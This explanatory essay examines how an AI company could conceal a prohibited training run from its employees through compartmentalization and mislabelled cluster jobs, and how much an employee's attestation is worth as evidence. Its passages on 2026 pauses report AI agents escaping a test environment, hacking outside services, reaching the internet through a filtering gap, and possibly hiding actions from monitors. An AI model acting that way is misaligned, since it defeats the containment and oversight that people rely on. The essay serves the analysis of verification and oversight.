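# Hiding a prohibited training run from the staff of an AI company

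## What would a developer have to hide, and from whom?

A training pause is a commitment by an AI company, or an order to it, to stop a defined kind of AI training for a time. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused parts of its training twice between July and October 2026, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, held back some of its work that year. People outside a company mostly learn of a pause from the company's announcements. If they doubt an announcement, they would naturally ask the employees, who work with the machines and with the people who run them.

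Suppose an engineer answers with an attestation, a signed statement that to her knowledge the company is keeping the rule. She writes that she saw no prohibited run, meaning no training job that the pause forbids. Even if she is honest, her statement covers only the part of the company she can see. Its value depends on both her honesty and how likely someone in her position would have been to notice a prohibited run.

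A small calculation shows how much turns on this. Take someone who, before asking, puts the chance of a prohibited run at 20 percent. If the engineer would have noticed nine such runs in ten, her honest "I saw none" lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If she would have noticed only one in ten, it lowers the chance to about 18 percent, which is hardly a change. (With a prior chance p and a chance v of noticing, the new figure is p(1 − v) divided by p(1 − v) + 1 − p.)

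OpenAI has had the same problem with the automated monitors that check its AI agents for misbehaviour. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered all the training and inference runs that used tools. The absence of an alert was therefore no evidence about the runs that were not covered. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, also found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). In the same way, an employee who notices nothing suspicious has no evidence about the runs they cannot see.

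### How a developer makes a model

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account of how a developer trains a model. The developer builds a very large computer, uses it to pretrain the model on a huge amount of unsorted data, and then uses various techniques to draw out the abilities the model has acquired.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training software feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this step over very large amounts of data. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as good answers to customers'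 questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An RL run therefore spends much of its time producing text, as a model in ordinary use does.

Evaluation and inference do not change a model's weights. Evaluation means testing a model to measure what it can do or how it behaves. Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs, for customers or for the company's own researchers.

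In principle, a pause could clearly separate work that changes a model's weights from work that does not. A pause on only "RL" or "pretraining" would be harder to define, because it depends on a boundary between stages of training. Pachocki concedes in his essay that progress in algorithms can blur such boundaries, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models discover novel insights* (2025) reports an interview in which he questioned whether pretraining and RL should count as separate stages.

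All this work takes place on clusters, which are large groups of chips, often many thousands, joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. Software called a scheduler assigns jobs to the chips and records each one, typically with its owner, name, number of chips and running time. The name is usually whatever the person who submitted the job typed in. A training job also periodically saves copies of the model's state, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work.

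### Limiting who knows, and mislabelling what they see

A developer that carried on with a prohibited run would have to hide a job that occupies many chips for a long time, the code and data behind it, a growing series of checkpoints, and eventually a better model. It would have to hide these from employees who see very different amounts of the company's work. The researchers who tune a run examine it in detail every day. The engineers who keep the cluster working can see that chips are busy but may not know why. Many employees in sales, law or product design see neither the run nor the cluster, and know only what colleagues and managers tell them about training.

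The company would have some reason to fear what its staff might do. Business Today, citing an Axios report that drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, describes disagreement at OpenAI and Anthropic over the risks of new models. Some employees think the problems are fixable, and others think companies should stop training new models altogether. An employee who wants training to stop might well report a prohibited run if they discovered one.

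One way to conceal a prohibited training run is compartmentalization, which means telling each person only what their own task requires. One team might prepare a dataset and another repair faulty chips, while only a small group knows that both tasks serve the prohibited run. The other way is to give the work a false label, a permitted description such as "evaluation", so that staff who see the job have no reason to investigate it.

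Neither method works well alone. If the company only restricts who knows about the run, other staff may still notice that their jobs wait longer for chips, or that a large block of the cluster is busy when training has supposedly stopped. When they ask what is running, a company without a cover story can only refuse to answer, which is likely to raise more suspicion than the busy chips did. If the company only labels the run as something else, such as an evaluation, any competent colleague who opens the job can tell that the label is false, because an evaluation should not be updating weights and saving a new checkpoint every few hours.

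The two methods complement each other because restricted access keeps most employees from checking the label, and the label gives a plausible explanation for what they can still see. A statement from an employee who saw only a plausible job name is therefore weaker evidence than one from an employee who could open the job and read its code.

### What the 2026 pauses left running

A developer that gives a prohibited training run a false label has to label it as an activity the pause permits, and the wording of the pause determines which activities those are. OpenAI's two pauses differ greatly in what they permit.

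The earlier one followed an incident in July 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four other services. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment" and was still holding back its largest planned RL run. It had also halted some inference in its research clusters and kept many workloads of a forthcoming model, Astra, on hold until it could move them to more secure environments. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run waited, and Fortune reports that other research and product work did too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large RL run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

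A prohibited run would have run alongside many permitted jobs during those two weeks. The central commitment covered only RL on one class of models, not pretraining or fine-tuning. Even an RL job was not necessarily a violation, since it could have been training an older model or one that nobody intended to release. An engineer watching the job could not have told from the chips or the code whether the model was intended for release, and would have had to take someone's word for it. OpenAI wrote in a separate post that the pause "did not halt all research".

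Press summaries were broader than the terms of the pause. The Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described the summer episode as the first of two times in three months that OpenAI "halted development of its models". If a reporter had asked an employee whether development had halted, the employee could truthfully have said no without having seen any breach of the terms.

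September's pause was much wider. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web during a training run found a gap in the network filtering and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

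Because the stricter pause also banned evaluation, a developer could no longer use it as a convenient false label for a training run, at least for the top models. Other explanations were still available. The phrase "with tool-use" may qualify all three banned activities or only the last, and if it qualifies all three, a training job without tools would have been allowed. Work on less capable models could continue. Meeting the condition for ending the pause also required running models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments, which involves inference with tools. So even during the stricter pause, an employee who noticed busy chips could have been told, truthfully, that they were being used for permitted red-teaming, and could not have known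 from that explanation alone whether it was true.

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, after what it counted as 11 days. Neither is pretraining, so OpenAI's statement leaves open whether pretraining ever stopped. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident, but Condon places the decision to halt development on Friday 25 September, hours after another disclosure. Other training may have continued in between. The Straits Times dates the company's account of the restart to 23 October, about three weeks later. An outsider who knew only of the September announcement would have thought the pause was still in force during those weeks, while staff on the research clusters were running training jobs again with the company's approval. An attestation about a pause needs to include dates, because otherwise an honest witness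 and an honest listener could have different periods in mind.

OpenAI also promised not to resume training the particular model that had reached the internet, according to IANS. That promise covers one set of weights and has no end date, so it still applies now that the pause is over. An employee can confirm that OpenAI is keeping it only by knowing which checkpoint a later run started from. The company told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again.

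In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the setting in which a model attempts its tasks, for example a simulated computer with files to repair. A pause of this kind leaves other RL environments in use, so its scope depends on who classifies them. A staff member might know exactly what a running environment contained and still be unable to tell whether it was on the paused list. Business Today adds that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security. A delay is even less restrictive, because it prohibits nothing once training starts.

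### Limits on activity, on computing and on results

All of these pauses restrict an activity, and people can mislabel an activity. A limit could instead apply to the amount of computing, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second perform about 10^25 FLOP in thirty days, whatever their owners call the job. If a rule counted every operation on the cluster, a developer would gain nothing by mislabeling a job. Mislabeling could still help under a rule that counts only training, because someone must decide which operations belonged to training and which jobs together made up one run.

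A limit on computing also loosens over time, because better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks such gains make up a very large part of the current acceleration in AI research. The staff member had doubts about using perplexity as the measure for slowing development but preferred it to computing alone.

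On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. These limits would apply to how good a model has become, regardless of how the developer achieved it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. It is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also known as the cross-entropy loss, is the average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed. Perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always split its probability equally between the correct token and one other would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

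According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026), OpenAI measures its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. It gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its recent models. The models reportedly began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is customary, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37 percent to about 47 percent.

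Pachocki himself lists weaknesses of the measure, quoted in Mint's *Explained* (2026). Developers test on different data, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Microsoft could report a comparable figure, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, only because it used OpenAI's test set and the same tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. Its minimum is above zero, since no model can predict everything, but nobody knows what that minimum is. Near it, a small improvement in the score goes with a large gain in ability, so a slightly wrong or dishonest figure would hide a large difference in ability.

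For concealment, perplexity's most important weakness is that it leaves out progress made after pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. A cap on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A developer under such a cap would not need to hide an RL run, so limiting those runs would depend on the "other measurements" in Pachocki's wording.

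Under a cap on the model's score, a pretraining run is permissible when it starts and becomes prohibited when the score passes the limit. Nothing changes at that moment in the chips, the code or the job's name, so the developer would have to hide only the score, which few people see. A cluster engineer could watch the whole run without knowing whether it passed the limit. The useful witnesses would be the researchers who measure the model on the test text.

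How anyone would check their figure is still undecided. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. His one example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

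## How much do AI companies already keep from their own employees?

AI companies already keep a good deal from most of their staff. Reports about OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta describe projects that only selected employees may discuss, training methods that only a few people know, and a team whose members do not appear on the internal organisation chart. The usual reason is fear of theft by competitors or foreign governments. A developer that wanted to hide a prohibited run could therefore use restrictions that its staff already accept as normal.

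### Closed projects at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI uses a practice called "tenting", in which only employees cleared for a project may have information about it. The Financial Times described the practice in July 2025, relying on unnamed people close to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the story. Its main example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI kept the code, data and conversations of the project, code-named "Strawberry", from other teams. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only cleared staff could talk about it in shared parts of the office.

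"It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to projects, but only to the parts they needed. Under the earlier arrangement, anyone with access would have known the whole project and could have said whether it included a particular kind of training run. Since the change, more employees know something about a project, but each may know too little of it to say.

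OpenAI's restrictions began in 2024 and tightened after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that OpenAI alleged was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms, kept some computers offline, and blocked every outside connection it had not expressly approved. According to City A.M.'s *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the company told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any specific breach. The measures made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development.

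*Reflections on OpenAI* (Calvin French-Owen, 2025), published the same month, describes his year at the company, where he helped launch the coding agent Codex. He calls OpenAI "a very secretive place". Almost all communication went through Slack, and the company had several Slack workspaces with different permissions. An employee without access to a workspace would have missed most of what its members wrote to each other. OpenAI guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. French-Owen also regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally. Staff might also learn from the press that a training pause had begun or ended.

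Anthropic began dividing up its secrets in 2023, when it had about 150 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the system that year in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Some changes to a model's design make training more efficient, which has the same effect as owning more chips. Anthropic calls these changes "compute multipliers" and tells people about each one only if they need to know. As a result, very few people could leak all of the secrets, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. He said that if everyone at a company of 1,000 people knows every secret, the company is certain to have both a leaker and a spy.

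Hindustan Times' *Meta’s Elite AI Unit Sparks Tension With Old Guard*, a Wall Street Journal report from 2025, describes TBD Lab, a group of highly paid researchers whom Meta had recruited for its new AI organisation. They sat near Mark Zuckerberg's desk, in an area that required special badge access. Their names did not appear on the internal organisation chart, although colleagues could look up other people in the organisation. A Meta spokesman dismissed the reporting as "navel-gazing" and its claims as false, exaggerated or mischaracterised.

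Hiding names has an innocent explanation, since companies were trying to hire away each other's researchers. According to the same report, Safe Superintelligence, another AI company, discouraged its staff from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, partly for that reason. But hiding names would also make it harder for an outsider to question the people most likely to know about a training run. The outsider would first have to find out who they were, and most of their colleagues could not look that up.

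All of these accounts concern how a model works, who works on it or what the company earns. None describes a company that hid the existence of a large training run from its technical staff. According to Amodei, a compute multiplier can be as short as a one-line equation, so a few people can keep it to themselves. An engineer who has never heard of the multiplier can still see the run that uses it, because the run occupies chips and produces checkpoints. Breaking a pause in secret would require hiding the run itself, which is more conspicuous than the secrets companies are known to keep.

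### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed description of how far such restrictions could go. It sets out five levels of protection for the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. This knowledge is valuable because it reduces the computing power needed. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half about every eight months. The knowledge is hard to protect because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

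RAND's security levels are meant to stop theft, and each one addresses a more capable attacker than the one before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not discuss hidden training, so anything the levels suggest about it is an inference from their work.

They illustrate the levels with an imaginary company, FrontierOrg. Its Training Process team has developed a recipe, a combination of techniques and settings, that achieves a given ability with much less computing than competitors need. Dr. Chen, on the Data Curation team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data so that her team can decide what data to prioritise.

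With no protection, a baseline below level 1, she asks a colleague for the recipe on Slack. The colleague pastes the full recipe and the analysis behind it into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. She now knows as much about the recipe as she could learn from a document, as do many people who don't need it.

Level 1 adds ordinary computer security, such as a central login and encrypted, logged messages, but no compartments. Like any employee with a login, Dr. Chen can open the Training Process team's internal repository and read the whole recipe. She learns as much about it as before and can also look through the team's other work without asking anyone.

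At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. They follow this rule because of managers and custom, with little technical enforcement. Dr. Chen no longer has access to the repository by default. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The team head then sends her a summary of how the recipe's efficiency changes with the data. She learns from it that the team has an efficient recipe, but not what is in the recipe.

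Level 3 turns the custom into a formal system. Each compartment has a codeword unrelated to its subject, such as ALPINE for the Training Process team and SUMMIT for Data Curation. Employees sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, software limits access to listed people, and a monitoring system records transfers between compartments. When a researcher in ALPINE sends Dr. Chen a summary with the techniques removed, the transfer sets off an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. She learns roughly what she learned at level 2, but further questions would leave a record, and a pattern of requests to several compartments could draw suspicion.

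At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even someone with full control of every SUMMIT server could not read anything that belongs to ALPINE. Two authorised people in ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden marker that would identify her if it leaked. Software tracks any document she writes from the summary and restricts where she can send it. She learns no more about ALPINE's work than at level 3, and she can do less with the information.

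By level 5, the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings. Nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and employees who move between them must first complete a cooling-off period. Dr. Chen does not know who works in the ALPINE compartment, so she sends her request to administrators who are not allowed to see the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff working in pairs carry it to a handover point on removable media. Dr. Chen knows that ALPINE exists and has the answer to one question about it.

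If the Training Process team were carrying out a prohibited run, a witness like Dr. Chen would probably lose the most chances to discover it between levels 1 and 2. At level 1, she could come across the run while reading the team's files for another reason. From level 2 onwards, she depends on what a member of that team chooses to tell her, and a truthful summary about data would not need to mention the run. Levels 3 and 4 make it riskier for her to look further. Level 5 also removes informal clues, such as a friend on the team who seems unusually busy even though their work has supposedly stopped.

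This can greatly affect how strong her testimony is as evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that she would notice such a run 60 percent of the time at level 1 and 5 percent of the time at level 5. Starting from the same 20 percent estimate as in the earlier calculation, her honest "I saw none" lowers the chance of a prohibited run to about 9 percent at level 1, but only to about 19 percent at level 5.

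Two of RAND's measures would be especially useful to a developer hiding a training run. At level 5, the most sensitive compartments use different suppliers or cloud accounts from the rest of the company, so that a thief who breaks into one does not gain access to another. A run on a separate account would not delay anyone else's jobs, and colleagues outside the compartment would not see unexplained chip use. At level 4, the security team plants slightly different altered versions of training recipes and internal documents to trace who leaks them. Employees therefore could not be sure that a technical document was accurate, even if the company was keeping all its promises.

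Other measures would make concealment harder. Level 4 calls for security and access records to be kept where nobody can overwrite them. It requires people in powerful roles to take holidays and rotate their duties, so that a colleague takes over and may discover misuse. Independent assessors test how well each compartment is isolated. These measures would create evidence of a hidden run and bring in people who might notice it. But the company would hold the records and choose the assessors, whose task would be to look for leaks. The measures would help outsiders only if the company shared the results or someone spoke up.

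Few companies, if any, are likely to work at the top of this scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already take many of the lower-level measures, and that level 3 is within reach of an ordinary company. Levels 4 and 5 would change how an organisation works and might require a government's help. Companies also don't adopt measures in order of level. OpenAI's fingerprint scans and offline computers resemble measures on RAND's level 4 list, while its tents, as the press describes them, look more like level 2 or 3. Meta's hidden names resemble level 5, although colleagues knew where TBD Lab sat. Someone judging an employee's statement would therefore learn little from the company's overall level, and more from whether that employee could have opened the other team's files.

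### What employees learn anyway

*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, by Buck and Anders, suggests that employees still learn a good deal despite these barriers. The post gives the views of Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who works outside the large AI companies but often talks to people inside them. He guesses that a technical employee "probably closes more than half" of the gap between what a well-connected outsider like himself knows and what an AI company's chief executive knows, even though companies have "some compartmentalization".

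He also tries to measure the advantage in time. He imagines a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know some months from now, and asks how many months ahead would make it as useful as a job at a leading AI company. He estimates about two and a half. The employees he asked gave a similar median figure, but he is unsure of it and would like to see a proper survey.

These guesses make it implausible that AI companies tightly restrict what each employee knows, but they are weaker evidence about a prohibited run. Shlegeris weighs information by how useful it is for making AI safe, and much of what he has in mind, such as how companies train models to behave well, is knowledge that an employer expects its technical staff to have. Management would be deliberately hiding a prohibited run, so an employee could know most of what the chief executive knows and still not know about the run.

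Some secrets get out because people talk. Researchers at AI companies occasionally tell Shlegeris things that look to him like leaks of important secrets, and he often hears gossip about one company from friends at another. Staff also move between companies. By the time of the 2025 report on TBD Lab, Meta had recruited more than 50 people for its AI effort, at least 21 of them from OpenAI. Each would have brought some knowledge of a competitor's work.

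French-Owen also describes signs of openness at OpenAI. Senior executives regularly joined discussions on Slack, and engineers worked in one large shared code repository. When the Codex team needed help from experienced ChatGPT engineers, two of them joined the next day. People who move between teams this easily take what they know with them, which makes it harder to keep knowledge of a project within a fixed group.

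His account also shows how much employees can miss when nobody is hiding anything. Three or four prototypes of Codex existed before OpenAI decided to launch one, and he began on an internal project that resembled another team's product. The company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during his year there. An employee who had never heard of a particular training run might have been busy elsewhere, so their ignorance would not be evidence that the run was concealed or that it did not exist.

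OpenAI's work on o1 is the best-known case of a company keeping an important training advance to itself. Shlegeris notes that Q*, which he treats as an early form of o1, existed by November 2023, and that OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. OpenAI therefore kept the work secret for about ten months, possibly more, and had over 1,000 employees for at least part of that time. His second example is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished pretraining about seven months before releasing it.

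Both cases show that AI developers can keep a new model from the public for most of a year. They are weaker evidence about a prohibited run, because employees had little reason to reveal these projects. No pause was in force, and the secrecy protected a product they could expect to benefit from. An employee who kept quiet about o1 might speak up about a run that broke a public promise or an order. The ten-month figure also doesn't show how long OpenAI hid the project from its own staff. Employees with access to the project knew about it throughout, and others may have known it existed without being allowed to see the details.

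Shlegeris thinks competition has since shortened these delays, because a company that holds back a new model risks losing its lead. Anthropic, for example, published test results for its model Mythos one month after it began using the model internally, even though it had not released the model. Shlegeris expects secrecy to grow again if one company gets well ahead, which might happen if its AI systems speed up its research. This pressure to publish would also not apply to a prohibited model, since announcing it would expose the violation.

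### What staff may tell outsiders

An employee who knows something may still not be free to say it. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over how they had handled sensitive information.

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. On 1 September the technology publication The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI then began to investigate the leak, and its security team called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It suspected them of passing information about model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research researcher whom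 METR had contracted to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the three had used disappearing messages in their chats with him. A week later OpenAI fired them in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI told the press on 1 October that the three safety researchers it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). In a longer statement on 9 October, it wrote that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It did not say what the breach was, only that it went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It also wrote that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

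The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, whose work included dealing with METR, says OpenAI told him he had used unsanctioned channels to do it. Balesni had been promoting a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and had reported it herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself had not been a problem, and that the unapproved use of Signal had not been the only reason for the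 firings. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute, but in both accounts, safety researchers at OpenAI knew sensitive information about its model designs. Balesni had posted a link to an earlier proposal by Greenblatt in a Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki, and the three say they raised concerns inside the company about designs it might adopt. Important technical plans had clearly reached people who were not building the models. None of the reports suggests that the three had discovered, or tried to reveal, a prohibited run.

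The firings also show the difference between stating an opinion and revealing a fact. In September, Balesni had written publicly that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI maintains that such criticism played no part in its decision. The dispute concerned information about the company's technology. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo had reported in The Information that OpenAI fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Anthropic also treats model designs as especially sensitive. It gave METR staff "employee-like access", but told employees not to share model architectures with them.

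An employee who wanted to report a prohibited run would have to disclose facts such as which model was training and what the run was for. Some of those facts could fall under the same rules as the information in the OpenAI case. The three researchers wrote in an open letter that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account. If employees are afraid to speak, some will refuse to answer questions about training even when they have nothing to reveal. An outsider could not tell their refusal from that of an employee who was hiding a prohibited run.

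### Why secrecy is weak evidence of a violation

Companies set up most of these restrictions before there was any pause. Anthropic was limiting knowledge of its training methods in 2023, OpenAI was tenting projects in 2024, and Meta had closed off TBD Lab by 2025. A developer that kept a pause would still have designs to protect, and would probably go on protecting them in the same way. If a company would have closed off its newest model whether or not it was breaking the pause, someone who thought a violation 20 percent likely should still think so after discovering the closed project.

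A new restriction that appeared just after a pause began would be somewhat more informative, but it could still have an innocent reason. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, for example, followed security failures. One would expect a company to tighten access whether it was repairing its security or hiding a run.

Established secrecy would still make a violation easier. Refusing to explain why chips are busy arouses suspicion mainly at companies where staff normally discuss their work. At a company with tents, "I can't talk about that" is an ordinary reply, and a colleague who respects the rules will stop asking. The developer would need fewer false labels because fewer people would expect an explanation. It would also already have a procedure for deciding who may join a project, which managers could use to exclude anyone likely to object.

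## What can employees see of the code and the computing clusters?

A closed project still has to run on machines that people outside the project maintain. A large job uses the company's scheduler, storage, network and electricity, and each of these leaves records. Whether an employee would notice a prohibited run depends on which records they can open and whether those records distinguish training from permitted work.

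There appears to be no systematic survey of what employees of the leading AI companies can see of their clusters. The public evidence consists of engineering papers, software manuals and press reports, and much of it is old. OpenAI's posts about its clusters date from 2018 and 2021, and Meta's paper dates from 2024. Running thousands of chips requires keeping track of them, so these documents are still good evidence of the kinds of records a large job produces, but they are poor evidence of who is allowed to read those records in 2026.

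### The trail of one large job

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two clusters at Meta's research division. They had about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for training, and their scheduler was Slurm, which is also common in scientific supercomputing. As a hypothetical example, a training run might occupy 4,000 GPUs on the larger cluster for thirty days.

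To start the run, a team needs access to enough chips. At Meta, each project had an allocation that capped the number of GPUs its members could use. OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes a similar system. (Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many machines, and a node is one machine.) A file in each cluster listed the research teams and their shares, and software set aside machines to match. A team that suddenly needed 4,000 chips would probably need a larger share, so somebody would have to edit the file. But OpenAI also let low-priority jobs borrow other teams' capacity with little coordination, so a team could sometimes use more than its listed share.

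Someone then submits the job, and it waits in the queue. The chips in a large training job constantly exchange results, so the scheduler has to provide all of them at once. Meta's larger cluster was 83 percent busy on average, which left about 2,700 chips free. This run needs more than that, so the scheduler would have to interrupt other jobs or wait for them to finish. Meta allowed its scheduler to interrupt any job that had run for two hours.

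Employees get a first clue when a hidden training run interrupts their jobs. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi et al., 2025) reports that medium-sized jobs lost the most time to scheduling on Google's internal fleet of TPUs, the company's own AI chips. The scheduler avoids interrupting very large jobs because restarting them wastes a lot of computing time, and small jobs finish quickly or fit in elsewhere. Researchers with medium-sized experiments might therefore be the first to feel the effects of a hidden run. But they could learn little from a delay alone, because delays also have ordinary causes. Users submitted about 11,600 jobs a day to Meta's two clusters, and any downtime caused long queues. At Google, very large jobs took up a growing share of the fleet over the year shown in the paper, so one more would not have seemed strange.

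Once the training run starts, it appears in the scheduler's records. Meta limited each job to seven days, so a thirty-day run would appear as at least five jobs, which an employee would have to connect by their owner, name or size. Size would help most, because jobs using 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1 percent of all jobs at Meta, though they used 12 percent of the GPU resources. Anyone who sorted the list by size would soon find the run.

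Other software monitors the hardware while the job runs. Meta's software checked every machine in its clusters every five minutes for faults such as GPU errors and broken network links. After a serious fault, the scheduler took the machine out of service and restarted its jobs elsewhere. OpenAI's biggest jobs halted if any part failed, then resumed from the last checkpoint. A run on 500 machines with eight GPUs each would probably have several such failures in a month. Each failure would leave a record but would not necessarily involve an engineer, because Meta's system automatically put interrupted jobs back in the queue.

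The job also writes logs and checkpoints to storage, where they remain after it ends. A storage engineer might notice a folder that grows by the same large amount every few hours. It is less certain that anyone has an overview. Kokolis and colleagues wrote that they had no reliable way to track, across all jobs, the time spent saving checkpoints or redoing lost work, so the people who ran the clusters could not easily say which jobs were saving checkpoints or how often.

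OpenAI's system measured each job's network traffic, separating internet traffic from traffic inside the cluster, and researchers could plot their own use. Meta's clusters had a dedicated network on which chips exchanged gradients, the corrections to a model's weights calculated during training. Heavy traffic there would be a sign of training, though other large jobs can also use a network heavily. The chips also draw power throughout a run. The people who supply the building's power and cooling have to monitor that load, but they can't tell from a reading for the whole building which job is using the power.

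Finally, somebody's budget has to cover the run. Four thousand chips running for thirty days use 2.88 million GPU-hours, and Slurm can total such usage by user and by account. Google's analysts can also divide its computing by product area and by phase (training, serving users in real time, or bulk inference). OpenAI evidently has some breakdown by purpose too, because Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the company disclosed a hundredfold rise, over six months, in the proportion of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code. A prohibited run would have to appear in such a breakdown under a false label, or leave a gap between the chips the company has and the chips it can account for.

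### Who sees which part of the trail

The table lists what people in seven roles would normally see. The first two rows draw mainly on the engineering documents. The others are largely inferred from what a large job requires, because AI companies have published little about what their finance staff, data-centre operators and cloud suppliers can see.

| Role | What they normally see | What they would need to tell training from other work |
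|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Their own jobs, code and results; other people's jobs if the scheduler allows it | Access to the other team's code and job settings |
| Cluster engineer | Each job's owner, name, size, running time and failures | The program the job runs, or proof that it saves changed weights |
| Data engineer | Datasets in preparation, and the storage they occupy | Knowledge of which job reads the data, and whether it changes a model |
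| Security staff | Logins, alerts and unusual network connections | A reason to examine a job that breaks no security rule, and someone who can interpret it |
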